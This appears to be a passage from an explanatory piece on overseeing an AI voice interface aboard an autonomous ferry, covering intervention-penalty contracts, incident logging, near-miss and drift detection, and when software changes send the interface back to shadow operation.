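The contract is also a warning about how to reward progress, because its penalties depend on how often humans intervene. According to *Griper kapteinen inn når en selvkjørende ferge feiler?*, an opinion article by safety researchers in Teknisk Ukeblad, Fjord1 must log every human intervention in the automated functions. From 2027, at least 10 percent of departures, and five days in a row, must run without one, rising to 80 percent and 20 days in a row by 2034. If the company falls too far short, it loses 12 million kroner, an amount that increases each year, and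 it could lose up to 240 million over the contract.

According to the paper, crews will probably take control in obvious danger whatever the penalty, but the penalties will probably make them wait longer when they are in doubt. Earlier research by the same team found that ferry crews felt pressure from such contracts, for instance to sail a little faster to keep to the timetable. The paper gives no data on interventions under the new contract. The 2027 requirement also leaves crews free to intervene on most departures, so any pressure should be mild at first and grow towards 2034. The paper acknowledges that the Norwegian Public Roads Administration probably wants to push companies to provide good enough technology.

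A company introducing a conversational interface could create the same pressure by setting a target for calls handled without a human. An operator who interrupts a correct answer delays the caller by a few seconds, but one who waits to be sure may let a false answer stand. The company should not reward operators for intervening either rarely or often. It can review each intervention to find out what made the operator doubt the interface.

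### Logs, near misses and drift

After an incident, investigators need to reconstruct what everyone heard and what the ship knew at the time. For each call, the log should contain:

- the recording, the transcript and the recogniser's confidence in each word
- the frozen state, the plan's version number and every draft, including rejected ones
- the result of each check, the operator's action and the time it took
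- the message sent and any readback
- the tracks of both ships until they are clear of each other
- the versions of all the software in use

All the clocks have to show the same time, because a ten-second error could make a correct answer seem to come after the plan changed. The ship should keep a copy on board in case the link fails.

The tracks are essential because a conversation can go wrong even if every answer is true. Suppose Northern Star correctly says that it will pass behind Marta, but Marta's officer hears "ahead" and slows down. If Northern Star then replans and the ships pass safely at 0.3 miles, the exchange would look like a success in a log of answers alone. Adding the tracks would reveal a near miss, because they would show that Marta slowed immediately after an answer that gave the officer no reason to slow.

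Software can look for such cases by flagging passing distances well below the announced figure, sudden manoeuvres after an answer, repeated questions and wrong readbacks. People have to report the cases it misses. Vessel traffic service staff hear both sides of a conversation and can report confusion that went undetected on the ship. An officer on a passing ship has no reason to know where to send a report, so the company could publish a contact address in local sailing notices. Operators will report their own mistakes only if they don't expect to be punished.

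Drift is a gradual change in performance without any change to the software. A new ferry company might bring crews with an unfamiliar accent, or callers might learn that the ship is automated and start using shorter sentences. Counting wrong answers is a slow way to detect drift. At an error rate of 0.027 percent, there would be about three wrong answers across six ships in three months. The company could return the interface to approval if there were eight in that time, which would happen by chance about 1 percent of the time if the error rate had not changed. But if the error rate tripled, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of counting fewer than eight.

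Rejected drafts give an earlier signal because they are much more common. At the rates used earlier, the answer check rejects nearly 5 percent of drafts, or about 81 in two weeks for six ships. If the company investigates whenever the two-week count reaches 100, roughly one period in 40 will produce a false alarm. A 50 percent rise in rejections would almost always bring the count to 100 within two weeks.

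The rejection count misses errors that the model and the check share, such as confusing the ships Marta and Martha. The count can even fall while these errors increase, if the recogniser becomes more confident about the wrong ship. A person should therefore listen to a random sample of calls and compare what the caller said with what the interface recorded. Sampling one call in 20 would mean listening to six calls a day for six ships.

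### When a change sends the interface back

When the company changes the software, the ships or the operators' workload, some of the evidence for each stage no longer counts.

| Change | Where the new version starts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Shadow operation | Any answer may differ |
| Prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each question | Shadow operation | One new instruction can affect replies it was not meant for |
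| Planner | Shadow operation | The ship may manoeuvre in ways the interface has never had to describe |
| Speech recogniser | Shadow operation | It may mishear different words or different speakers |
| One fixed sentence | Approval, for that sentence only | Engineers can test every use of it in software |
| More ships per operator | Supervised speech, until new handover drills succeed | The operator will be busy more often |

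A prompt change can introduce faults, even though it looks like the least risky change because it involves no new software. Suppose callers complain that replies are too long, and an engineer adds "be brief" to the prompt. The model may then leave out the time of the turn. If the answer check requires a time, it will reject these drafts and the operator will get more handovers. If nobody made the time a requirement, the incomplete answers will reach callers.

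A new planner can make officers rely less on the interface even if the interface describes every plan correctly. If the old planner revised its plan in about one in 20 encounters and the new one does so in one in four, Northern Star will send about five times as many corrections. Each may be true, but officers who keep hearing new intentions may stop relying on any of them. Tests of single answers would miss this problem, but shadow operation would show how many corrections the ship would have sent.

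Going back to shadow operation need not interrupt the service. The old version can keep speaking while the new one drafts answers to the same calls, and reviewers can concentrate on the calls where their answers differ. If the company has changed the planner, the new version's answers have to match the new planner's plans, which the ship isn't following yet, so the new version's predictions become less reliable as the encounter goes on. Once the new version has passed, the company can let it speak on one ship before installing it on the other five.

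An urgent repair can't wait for 25 days of shadow operation. If someone finds a security flaw that lets outsiders control the interface, the company has to stop using the old version. It can install the repaired version immediately in the approval stage, where the operator reads every draft while the company gathers evidence again. It can do this at short notice only if its operators still have the screens, time and practice to approve drafts for all six ships.
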